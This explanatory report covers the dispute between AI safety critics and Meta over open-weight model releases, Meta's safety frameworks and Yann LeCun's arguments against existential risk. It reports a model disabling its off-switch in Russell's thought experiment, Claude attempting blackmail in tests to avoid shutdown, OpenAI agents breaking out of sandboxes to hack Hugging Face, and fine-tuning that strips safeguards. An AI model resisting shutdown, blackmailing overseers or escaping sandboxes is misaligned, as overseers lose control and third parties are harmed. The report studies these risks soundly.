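# AI safety researchers' criticism of Meta over catastrophic risk, and what came of it

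## Who are the parties, and what is the dispute about?

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also builds large language models, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots. From July 2023 until 2025 it let almost anyone download its best models, and AI safety researchers and campaigners objected. They wanted Meta to hold back models that could help someone cause mass casualties, and to adopt a serious policy for testing them. They also wanted its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, to stop dismissing the idea that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that open release spreads power widely and lets outsiders find and fix flaws. People can read the outcome either way. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced its most capable models on 12 October, and Meta offers them through its own services, not as downloads. Three days later,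 Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of an earlier model for others to download. Meta's risk policy now covers the loss of human control over AI, yet in September Zuckerberg (2026) argued that each lab should set its own pace, when others wanted the labs to slow down together. Where Meta did move towards its critics' position, it may have done so for its own reasons.

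### The critics and what they fear

The AI safety community is a loose collection of researchers, non-profits, forum writers and campaigners who work on preventing large-scale harm from advanced AI. Two of its organisations, the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Control AI, have criticised Meta by name. TIME quoted staff of both in July 2024, when Zuckerberg published a long defence of open release.

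The AI safety community is divided over whether to pause the development of advanced AI and whether companies should let people download models. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to arrange a pause, as he said again in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). Others work inside AI companies and press for better testing of models that they expect to be built anyway. When the first of Meta's models leaked in March 2023, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote that "Open sourcing these models was a terrible idea", according to *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, a news report copied to the Future Timeline forum. But some safety research depends on downloadable models, because outsiders cannot examine the inner workings of a model kept on a company's servers. *Meta’s large language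 model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) described the same split among AI researchers generally. Some hoped that outside scrutiny would expose a model's faults, while others expected bad actors to gain most.

Some of Meta's critics came from outside this community. In a letter from the US Senate (2023), members of a subcommittee on privacy and technology asked Zuckerberg how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing its model. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) contrasted Meta's view with that of Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of its rival OpenAI, who said that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". OpenAI sold access to closed models, and Zuckerberg later suggested that such companies had a commercial motive for warning about open ones. In August 2026, the policy counsel of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer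 that Zuckerberg was right about open-source AI, but that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's version of it.

The feared harms differ enormously in size. Ladish's complaint in 2023 was about personalised spam and phishing, and the senators' concerns included fraud, malware and harassment. The safety community's main quarrel with Meta is about catastrophic risk, which is the risk of harm on a very large scale. A typical example is a small group that uses an AI model to help make and spread a dangerous virus, killing a great many people. Existential risk is the extreme case, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The usual example is a highly capable AI system that pursues its own aim, resists every attempt to shut it down, and leaves people with no say in what happens afterwards. Some people give existential risk special weight even when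 they think it unlikely, because a society could recover from an epidemic but humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe.

Loss of control falls between the two. It means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot regain that ability. Whether this amounts to an existential catastrophe depends on how powerful the system is. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists loss of control among the catastrophic risks the company tests for, along with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

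### What it means to release a model's weights

A language model produces text by doing arithmetic on the text it receives. The arithmetic uses a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training until the output is good. Nearly everything a model can do is stored in its weights. The program that runs them is short by comparison, and free versions are easy to find, so anyone who has the weights file effectively has the model.

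Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta says that two Apple desktop computers can run it, so a person could use it at home despite its size. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies Muse Spark Open as a version of a model that Meta had previously kept on its own servers.

Releasing open weights means publishing a model's weights file so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta and many journalists call this "open source", but TechCentral.ie's *Zuckerberg puts quest for superintelligence at centre of personal vision* (2026) points out that the two are different. Open-source software comes with everything a programmer needs to rebuild it, whereas a company can publish a model's weights and withhold the training data. Meta's licences have also limited what users may do. Muse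 Spark Open, for instance, is free for many developers but not for all.

Most of Meta's rivals sell access to their models through a website or an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to the model. The model stays on the company's computers, so the company can watch how customers use it and bar those who misuse it, as TIME explains. The company can also place filters between the customer and the model, such as OpenAI's filters against violent and sexual content, an example given by The Decoder. If a new danger emerges, the company can fix the model for everyone at once or withdraw it.

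None of this works on a downloaded copy. The user runs it on a private machine, where the developer can't see requests or close an account. The user can leave out the filters and can also fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on new examples. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests through training, and further training can undo this. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because open weights raise problems of their own, but it also pointed developers to tools for training the model further.

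A release is also irreversible, as the history of Meta's first model shows. Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023 for researchers only, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Within about a week someone had put the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and they "quickly proliferated across the internet", in the words of CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. According to Mondaq, users then reposted the files on other sites, hobbyists got a mid-sized version working on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford University made a variant small enough for a mobile phone. Meta had not intended the leak, but a company that releases a model deliberately is in the same position. It can take down its own download page, and a court may punish a person who breaks the licence, but neither step deletes the copies that other people hold.

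How much harm a release causes depends on its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. If a would-be attacker can get equally good help elsewhere, a new release adds little risk, even though nobody can undo it.

### Who decided what at Meta

For most of the period Meta had two AI organisations. LeCun founded FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory, in 2013. A separate product group developed the Llama models that Meta released for commercial use, and put AI into the company's apps. The *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta's first safety framework, mentions both the laboratory and the product teams as places where Meta had built and released AI. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. LeCun was the company's most prominent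 voice on existential risk, but his role was scientific, so a critic who persuaded him would still have had to persuade the people who released Llama, and above all Zuckerberg.

Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive, and his shares carry a majority of the votes. He announced Llama 2 himself in July 2023, and the 2024 defence of open release appeared under his name. He also gave the first public sign of a change in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, where he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a hint that the company might scale back its open releases.

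A month before that letter, Zuckerberg had reorganised Meta's AI teams. In a memo of 30 June 2025, which Goldman obtained for *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org* (2025), he put the existing research and product teams into a new body, Meta Superintelligence Labs, along with a new laboratory for the next generation of models. ("Superintelligence" has no agreed definition, but usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything.) He appointed Alexandr Wang to run it as Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang had led Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI, and came to Meta as part of a $14.3 billion deal with Scale. He was 28 and not a veteran researcher. *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (Ars Technica, 2026) treats his appointment as a bet that an outsider would bring urgency after the established AI organisation had struggled.

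The new body's stated purpose was to build superintelligence. In August 2025 Wang divided it into four groups, which ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* and The American Bazaar describe. He led TBD Lab, which took charge of the large language models, including Llama. FAIR, the research laboratory that had once been separate from the product teams, became another group. Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, ran products and applied research, and Aparna Ramani ran infrastructure. Most of Meta's senior AI managers now reported to Wang.

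Under the second safety framework, which Meta published in April 2026, Wang also has a formal say over releases as chief AI officer. Before Meta adds safeguards to a new model, he and a subordinate, the director of alignment and risk, assign it a risk level, which determines the security measures Meta must take. Once the safeguards are in place, the two officers assess the remaining risk and can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. One passage of the framework lets either officer approve a model, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. Either way, Wang can approve the release of models built by the laboratory he runs.

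Zuckerberg announced a further step in August 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's independent board, instead of Zuckerberg, will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether the company follows them. The board's approval covers the criteria rather than each model, so Wang and his director presumably still decide on particular releases.

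### Timeline

- 24 February 2023: Meta offers the first LLaMA to researchers under a noncommercial licence.
- 3 March 2023: LLaMA's weights appear on 4chan.
- 18 July 2023: Meta releases the weights of Llama 2 for research and commercial use.
- 23 July 2024: Meta releases Llama 3.1, and Zuckerberg publishes his defence of open-source AI.
- February 2025: Meta publishes its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework.
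- 30 June 2025: Zuckerberg creates Meta Superintelligence Labs under Wang.
- 30 July 2025: Zuckerberg writes that Meta must be careful about what it open-sources.
- November 2025: LeCun announces that he is leaving Meta.
- 8 April 2026: Meta publishes the Advanced AI Scaling Framework and a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark, in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).
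- 10 August 2026: Zuckerberg publishes an essay on superintelligence, and Meta releases Muse Glimmer, a small open model.
- 12 October 2026: Meta introduces Muse Wonder through its API and its coding tool.
- 15 October 2026: Meta releases the weights of Muse Spark Open.

### What would count as traction

Several of these entries look like concessions to the safety community. Whether they are depends on what counts as success. A useful measure is traction, meaning a change in Meta's stated policy or conduct that can be traced at least partly to outside criticism. A new paragraph in a safety framework is enough, and so is a change Meta made partly for commercial reasons, as long as criticism also contributed. An angry reply from LeCun or a week of bad press doesn't count, because neither is a change in Meta's policy or conduct.

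The harder requirement for traction is showing that the critics influenced the change. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse, the personal assistant it launched in September 2026, for several months to work on safety and security, which is roughly the kind of change critics had asked for. He credited none of them and said that Meta did it "because it was clearly the right thing". Companies seldom admit to yielding to pressure, so neither his explanation nor the timing of the delay, after years of complaint, settles whether critics influenced it. Stronger evidence would be an account from inside the company, or a measure that follows a critic's proposal too closely for coincidence.

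## Why did Yann LeCun reject existential risk, and how was he answered?

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, a design that phone cameras and medical scanners still use (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and journalists often call the three the godfathers of AI. LeCun is the only one of them who is not deeply worried about human extinction from AI (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

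LeCun expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, though he doubts that language models will do so. He disagrees with the safety community about what goals such machines would have, how engineers would build them, and how much warning people would have if something went wrong.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

LeCun made his best-known argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination". People assume that an intelligent machine would want power, they wrote, because intelligence helped individuals among our primate ancestors to win power and leave offspring. But animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, they argued, and AI did not. They pointed to orangutans, which are highly intelligent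 and live mostly alone, and to female Asian elephants, which cooperate without a clear hierarchy. The males of both species do fight, but LeCun and Zador suggested that testosterone explains this better than intelligence does.

Safety researchers accept much of this argument. LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence supplies the means to reach a goal but does not determine the goal. This is close to what safety researchers call the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. But that idea is not reassuring by itself, because it also implies that intelligence would not make a machine care about people.

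Their main reply is that a machine can be dangerous without any instinct for power. Muehlhauser (2016), a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made the same argument three years earlier in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. He was answering a Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that only an AI designed to be malevolent could take over the world. Muehlhauser replied that he knew of nobody who feared malevolence. He and others feared that a machine would harm people incidentally while pursuing another goal.

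This fear rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate steps are useful for almost any goal. These steps include staying switched on, gathering resources and stopping people from changing the goal. A capable system therefore has a reason to take them whatever its goal is, and in particular to stop people from switching it off.

### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the Scientific American article on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the thread. His main opponent was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook.

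Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He modeled this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent takes actions that change its situation and collects rewards along the way. The best strategy is defined as the one with the highest expected total reward. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, and a person nearby has a probability *p* of switching the robot off before it gets the coffee. Russell also gave the robot a button that disables the person. If the robot ignores the person, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, nobody can stop it and its expected reward is 1. That is more than 1 − *p* however small *p* is, so the best strategy is to press the button, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a fear of death.

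LeCun replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to survive, so its owner can turn it off. He argued that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, or without a way to add more later. He also said that even a super-intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person, and that people could build a second machine to neutralise the first. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes kill people, which is true, but "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

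The answer about delivered coffee works only for tasks that end. Elliot Olds, a commenter who had raised instrumental convergence at the start, gave the example of a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a task that is never finished.

A more serious answer is to add safeguards, such as a penalty *c* that the designers subtract whenever the robot harms someone. Pressing the button would then bring 1 − *c*, so the robot would leave the person alone as long as *c* is larger than *p*. Zador made a related point, that people would retaliate against a killer robot and so make killing a poor strategy. But a penalty covers only the harms that its designers thought of. A robot that can shield its off switch without hurting anyone still gets the full 1, so it has a reason to do it. Zador himself mentioned a forcefield around the off switch as one of the many alternatives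 to killing people that an all-powerful robot would have. Russell replied that he also wants to prevent a robot that nobody can switch off.

For much of the thread, the two sides argued about different questions. Russell had proved that in his model, with that objective and that button, the robot's optimal action is to disable the person. LeCun and Zador replied by predicting that nobody would build such a robot. Russell was exasperated, and compared their reply to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He was right about his model, but a proof about a robot without safeguards could not show that real designers would leave the safeguards out, and LeCun denied that they would.

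Russell found better evidence in what LeCun had written about his own employer, Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this settled the matter, because competent engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw nothing remarkable in it, since bad side effects had emerged and the company had corrected them.

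Bengio, acting as mediator, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell would not accept the remaining risk when human survival was at stake. LeCun then said he thought everyone agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when harm appears. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with objectives that nobody could change.

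This is a fair statement of the central disagreement, but LeCun assumed that engineers would be able to change a machine's objectives. He wrote that they could physically modify its firmware. If instrumental convergence is right, a capable machine has a reason to stop them, because a new objective would interfere with the one it is pursuing.

In 2019 nobody could check any of this on a real system, but some evidence has since appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that in some test scenarios Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid being shut down. Test scenarios don't show how a model behaves in ordinary use, but this result counts against the idea that a machine will try to preserve itself only if someone gives it a survival instinct.

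### Guardrails in the objective

LeCun's proposed safeguards are part of a design he calls objective-driven AI. Its central part is a world model, which the system uses before acting to predict the results of various sequences of actions. The system scores each result on how well the task would go, applying guardrails such as a heavy penalty for hurting someone, and carries out the sequence with the best score. LeCun also wants part of the objective to be trainable, so that people can teach a machine to behave without rewriting its code. He expects controlling such a system to be much easier than controlling people, whose desires parents and laws can influence only from outside.

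The difficulty is what the objective leaves out. Muehlhauser quotes Russell's point that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values. People may care about one of those. For example, a system that runs a factory to maximise output might have a guardrail against injuring the workers, but nothing in its objective about keeping the river outside clean. The owners can add a guardrail for the river, but they will still have left out everything else they did not think of.

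Russell concluded that designers should stop giving machines a fixed objective. He preferred a machine that is uncertain about what people want and therefore leaves alone anything whose value is unclear. Bengio liked this approach, but he also warned LeCun that components that learn to judge another system's behaviour tend to be biased, so a learned guardrail might itself be wrong.

LeCun answered that societies have dealt with this problem for millennia. He regards corporations and governments as superhuman entities, and said that societies shape their conduct through laws, which they amend when they find a loophole. He used the same comparison on Twitter in April 2023 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky denied that a corporation is superhuman in the relevant way. He was not sure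 that all of Meta's employees combined were more brilliant in every respect than the mathematician John von Neumann. Another critic cited the East India Company, a corporation that acquired armies and took over large territories.

In their exchange, LeCun accused Yudkowsky of frightening teenagers, and Yudkowsky replied that LeCun worked for Facebook, which had itself contributed to teenage depression. LeCun's comparison of AI to organisations has some force, since people do restrain organisations far more capable than any individual. But he had admitted in 2019 that this restraint occasionally fails. Societies have survived those failures and rewritten their laws, and his argument depends on their being able to do the same when they fail to restrain AI.

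### Learning from mistakes

LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made aircraft safe, by building it, seeing what goes wrong and improving the design. He wrote in 2019 that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. In an interview for Fast Company's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*, he compared the language models of 2023 to a car that goes three miles an hour and often crashes. A better car, he argued, is faster and so more frightening, but it has brakes and airbags. At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

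Engineers can learn from a plane crash and change the design because the crash kills only the people on board and nearby. In his last comment in the 2019 thread, Bengio explained why AI might be different. As a system becomes more capable, it gets better at exploiting the gap between what people asked for and what they wanted, and each mistake does more damage. People might then have little time to react.

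LeCun's reply to this, which he gave in Seoul, is that AI advances step by step in many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear. He had earlier told Yudkowsky that, in the worst case, nobody would work out how to make such machines safe, so nobody would deploy them. This second claim assumes that a company would notice the danger and give up a valuable product.

At a Meta event in June 2023, LeCun was confident that people were "not stupid enough" to hand great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), according to Fortune (2023). This assumption was tested in July 2026, when some of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said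 the agents had done what OpenAI asked of them, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

LeCun may well be right about the cause. But in 2023 he gave an assurance that developers would test their systems properly, and three years later he was describing a leading developer that had not. A system that breaks into another company while doing exactly what its developer asked is also close to what Russell had warned about. In LeCun's favour, the hack was not a catastrophe, and OpenAI can build better sandboxes. Forlini mentions an OpenAI safety researcher who shares LeCun's low opinion of the labs' security but considers it one of the main reasons AI may do great harm.

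### Good AI against bad AI

If safeguards fail, LeCun would use other AI systems to stop the dangerous one. He first proposed this in the 2016 Facebook post, where he marked the passage as not entirely serious. He pointed out that a $30 toy could beat most people at chess because it does only one thing. Similarly, he argued, a narrow AI built only to destroy a malevolent general one would win if both had the same computing power, because the malevolent system would have to devote some of its effort to taking over the world. By 2019 he was making the argument seriously. He wrote that specialised machines always beat general ones, and that the defensive machines would act as a police force with authority over AI systems only.

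A specialist AI wins at chess, where the rules are fixed, but a hostile system could choose a form of attack that the specialist's builders had not foreseen. LeCun also assumed that both sides would have equal computing power, which nobody can guarantee. Bengio thought Russell was also objecting that the defensive machines would have weapons and might have faulty objectives. When Bengio suggested that a future AI might foil human attempts to set its objectives, LeCun answered that people could build an equally powerful AI to set them. That doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then set the second AI's objectives.

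Bengio has since proposed his own AI overseer, one without goals. Its core would only make honest predictions about how the world works, according to Fortune, and it could serve as an independent check on more powerful agents. If it worked, it would answer the worry about the second machine's objectives, because a system without goals has no reason to resist its owners.

LeCun has applied the same reasoning to people who would misuse AI. In November 2023 he asked whether open source could have prevented Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Benzinga reported that Hinton replied, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer", and added that the good guys would always have bigger ones. Hinton's joke points to a real gap in the argument, because having the stronger weapon does not protect anyone from being hit first. But the comparison is inexact, because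 an AI that finds a flaw in a program can also help repair it, while a nuclear weapon can only destroy. How much AI favours defenders probably depends on the kind of attack. Software companies can release a fix within hours, while a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

### Who gains from the fear?

LeCun has also attacked the motives of those who warn about extinction. In late 2023 he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying", according to Futurism. He wrote that they were attempting regulatory capture, meaning that they wanted rules that suited them. He argued that if governments believed AI might kill everyone, a few companies would end up controlling it and open research would suffer. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* records a public conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng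 earlier that year, in which LeCun opposed a six-month pause in AI development for related reasons.

Many people who gave the same warning had no such product to protect. Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A company's motive for making a claim is a reason to check the claim, not evidence that it is false. The same suspicion would also apply to LeCun, whose employer was giving its models away and had reason to oppose restrictions.

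Hinton wrote that by calling the risk of a takeover tiny, LeCun was putting great weight on his own opinion and almost none on that of many equally qualified experts. Benzinga reported LeCun's reply that Hinton and those experts were starting from mistaken assumptions. Pointing to the number of experts who disagreed could not refute this, but his reply did not specify which assumptions he meant.

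By October 2026 LeCun was explaining the warnings differently. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. He said that its followers in the AI companies suffered from paranoia, and he called Amodei "deluded", though Amodei denies being an effective altruist. LeCun also described the talk of extinction as the worst marketing campaign imaginable. These claims are hard to reconcile with his 2023 charge. A deluded person is not feigning fear to win favourable rules, and it would be odd for industry leaders acting out of self-interest to spread a message that harms the whole industry. The message could still hurt sales while helping with regulators, but LeCun has not made that case.

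### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued before a live audience against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued for it. Von Wendt (2023) summarises each speaker's position in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, and openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark.

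LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. Mitchell thought that AI would remain below human level for a long time and that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible and could go wrong, but thought that people would prevent this. He considered the risk about the same as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Tegmark put the risk from AI above 10%. Bengio expected superhuman AI within 5 to 20 years. He had long thought it was much further off, but changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4.

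According to von Wendt, LeCun also argued that intelligence is generally beneficial. This goes further than LeCun's article with Zador, where they wrote that intelligence could serve any goal. It is also harder to defend, because intelligent people have used their abilities for terrible ends.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% of those voting still supported it and 36% opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this three-point swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell. However, the voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and von Wendt did not know how many people had replied. The swing could easily have come from differences in who answered.

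### How the forecasts have fared

LeCun's claims about language models are easier to test than his claims about superhuman machines. In 2023 he told Fast Company that these models did not understand the world, could not plan, and could not do simple tasks that a ten-year-old would pick up in minutes. According to a Fortune headline that June, he predicted that they were a passing fad, and according to a reader of von Wendt's post, he said at the Munk Debate that they would soon be obsolete. He also suggested a test, quoted in Business Insider, saying that if AI were about to escape human control, it could teach itself to drive in 20 hours of practice, like a 17-year-old.

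LeCun thinks text is a poor way to learn about the physical world. According to Dina, he told a conference in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more from watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

Language models have not become obsolete. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes how Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026. It fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the famous Navier-Stokes problem. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*,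 stresses that Alpöge guided Claude for months, and denies that the result amounts to general intelligence. Even if he is right, it is hard to maintain that a system that contributed to such a proof merely repeats what people already know.

LeCun had by then narrowed his claim. In Seoul, five weeks before the proof, he said that today's AI only reproduces the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That exception matters a great deal for risk, because an AI system could use skill with software to break out of a sandbox or help build its successor, even if it couldn't drive a car. His doubts about AI in the physical world remain open, since a mathematical proof doesn't show how quickly a machine can learn to drive.

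This weakens some of his arguments more than others. His claim that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, his confidence in defensive AI and his suspicion of the companies do not depend on language models, so they are as strong or as weak as they were in 2019. But his belief that engineers will have time to learn from their mistakes depends on slow progress. So did his remark in the Facebook thread that, until someone had the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". He wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous then, but the agents that hacked Hugging Face were autonomous.

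LeCun's argument about guardrails depends partly on his claim that language models are weak. He may be right that engineers could build safe objective-driven AI, but this helps only if companies adopt his design, and most of them are building language models. In lectures he has called these models uncontrollable but too weak to be a threat. In Seoul he was milder, saying that developers can fine-tune them to withhold dangerous answers.

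### Did he speak for Meta?

By 2023 LeCun was a vice-president of Meta as well as its chief AI scientist. He advocated open release inside the company before he became its spokesman on the subject. Fast Company reports that Meta had often withheld its research for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. In January 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Google and Meta could have released something like ChatGPT but had chosen not to, which the magazine interpreted as gentle pressure on his superiors. He welcomed the release of Llama 2 that July. But the commercial Llama models came from Meta's product group, so his support does not show that he made the decision to release them.

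LeCun's views on extinction seem to have been his own, though von Wendt wondered whether his optimism was sincere or came with the job. LeCun already held these views in 2016, long before Meta had a language model to defend, and he has repeated them since leaving Meta. His own company now stands to gain if language models disappoint. That is a reason for caution about his technical forecasts, but much less so about his views on extinction, most of which are older than his company.

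Meta willingly gave him a platform, as it did at the June 2023 event, but it did not adopt his opinion as permanent policy. Its April 2026 risk framework, published about five months after he announced his departure, covers loss of control, the kind of scenario he had called preposterous.

### LeCun after Meta

LeCun told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. His new company, AMI Labs, is developing world models and raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round. In Paris he said he left because he thinks language models will not lead to real intelligence. That reason is technical, so his departure is not evidence that pressure from the safety community had an effect.

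LeCun's views on risk have hardly changed. In May 2026 he said that there was "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions, and that AI was another set of tools for making people more efficient (Fortune, 2026). In October he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Less than two weeks later he went to Seoul. Amodei and Altman were then voicing fears about losing control of AI, and people in the industry were discussing whether to slow down. LeCun opposed slowing down, saying that an AI takeover was science fiction and that present systems were not intelligent enough to control humanity.

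## Is releasing model weights dangerous?

The dispute over open weights was about models that Meta was already giving away, whereas LeCun and his critics argued mainly about machines that nobody had built yet. Few people on either side denied that releasing weights was irreversible. They disagreed about how much harm would follow and whether the benefits outweighed it.

### The case against release

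Critics first point out that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models in 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the models' safeguards hardly hindered its testing. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, which can also remove safeguards, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). But these companies still run the models themselves, so they can withdraw the fine-tuning service or close a customer's account.

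Nobody can do that with a downloaded copy. The developer therefore has to judge correctly, before release, what people will be able to do with the model for as long as anyone keeps it. This is difficult because a model can become more capable after release, including through tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of research on biological risk, describes how "scaffolding", software that lets a model make plans and operate other tools, can raise a system's abilities above those of the model alone.

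The developer cannot watch for misuse either. Kapoor and colleagues note, however, that some people use open models through hosting companies, which know what models they are running and could help with monitoring. They add that monitoring a closed model is less reliable than it sounds, because a request to find the flaws in a program may come from a criminal or a security engineer.

Critics think releasing even a harmless model can set a dangerous precedent. A company that gives away each new model attracts developers who count on getting the next one, and may find it hard to stop when a model turns out to be dangerous. The campaigners who protested outside Meta's San Francisco office in 2023 were objecting to models that look weak today, so their protest makes most sense as an attempt to stop the practice early. This is the most speculative part of the critics' case, because a company can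 change its mind, as Meta did when it kept its most capable models closed in 2026.

### Zuckerberg's defence

Zuckerberg answered the critics in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. According to TIME, he traced his support for openness to Meta's long struggle with Apple, which restricts what Meta can build for the iPhone and takes a share of its revenue. If developers everywhere adopted Llama, no rival could restrict Meta's AI in the same way. He also argued that open release would keep a few companies from holding all the power that AI brings.

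Kapoor and colleagues add specifics to this political argument. Users can change an open model's behaviour to suit themselves, whereas the developer of a closed model decides alone what it may say. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines and keep patients' records there. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later on the same open model, whereas companies regularly retire closed ones. Some research needs a model without filters, such as simulations of how people behave that include abusive speech. If many products rely on one model, a single flaw can affect all of them, so the variety that open models allow is a protection.

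One of the paper's 25 authors, Joelle Pineau, worked at Meta, but the paper did not exaggerate these benefits. It noted that much research also requires the training data, which companies often withhold. It also expressed doubt that open models would change the fact that only a few firms supply AI hardware.

Zuckerberg separated accidental harm from deliberate misuse. He argued that open models would cause fewer accidents because more people could inspect them, and he pointed to the good security record of open-source software. The comparison is only partly right. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, its maintainers publish a fix and users install it. Outsiders can also find flaws in an open model, and its developer can fix them in the next version, but someone who wants to exploit a flaw can keep the old version. Models are also harder to inspect, because nobody can read billions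 of numbers the way a programmer reads code.

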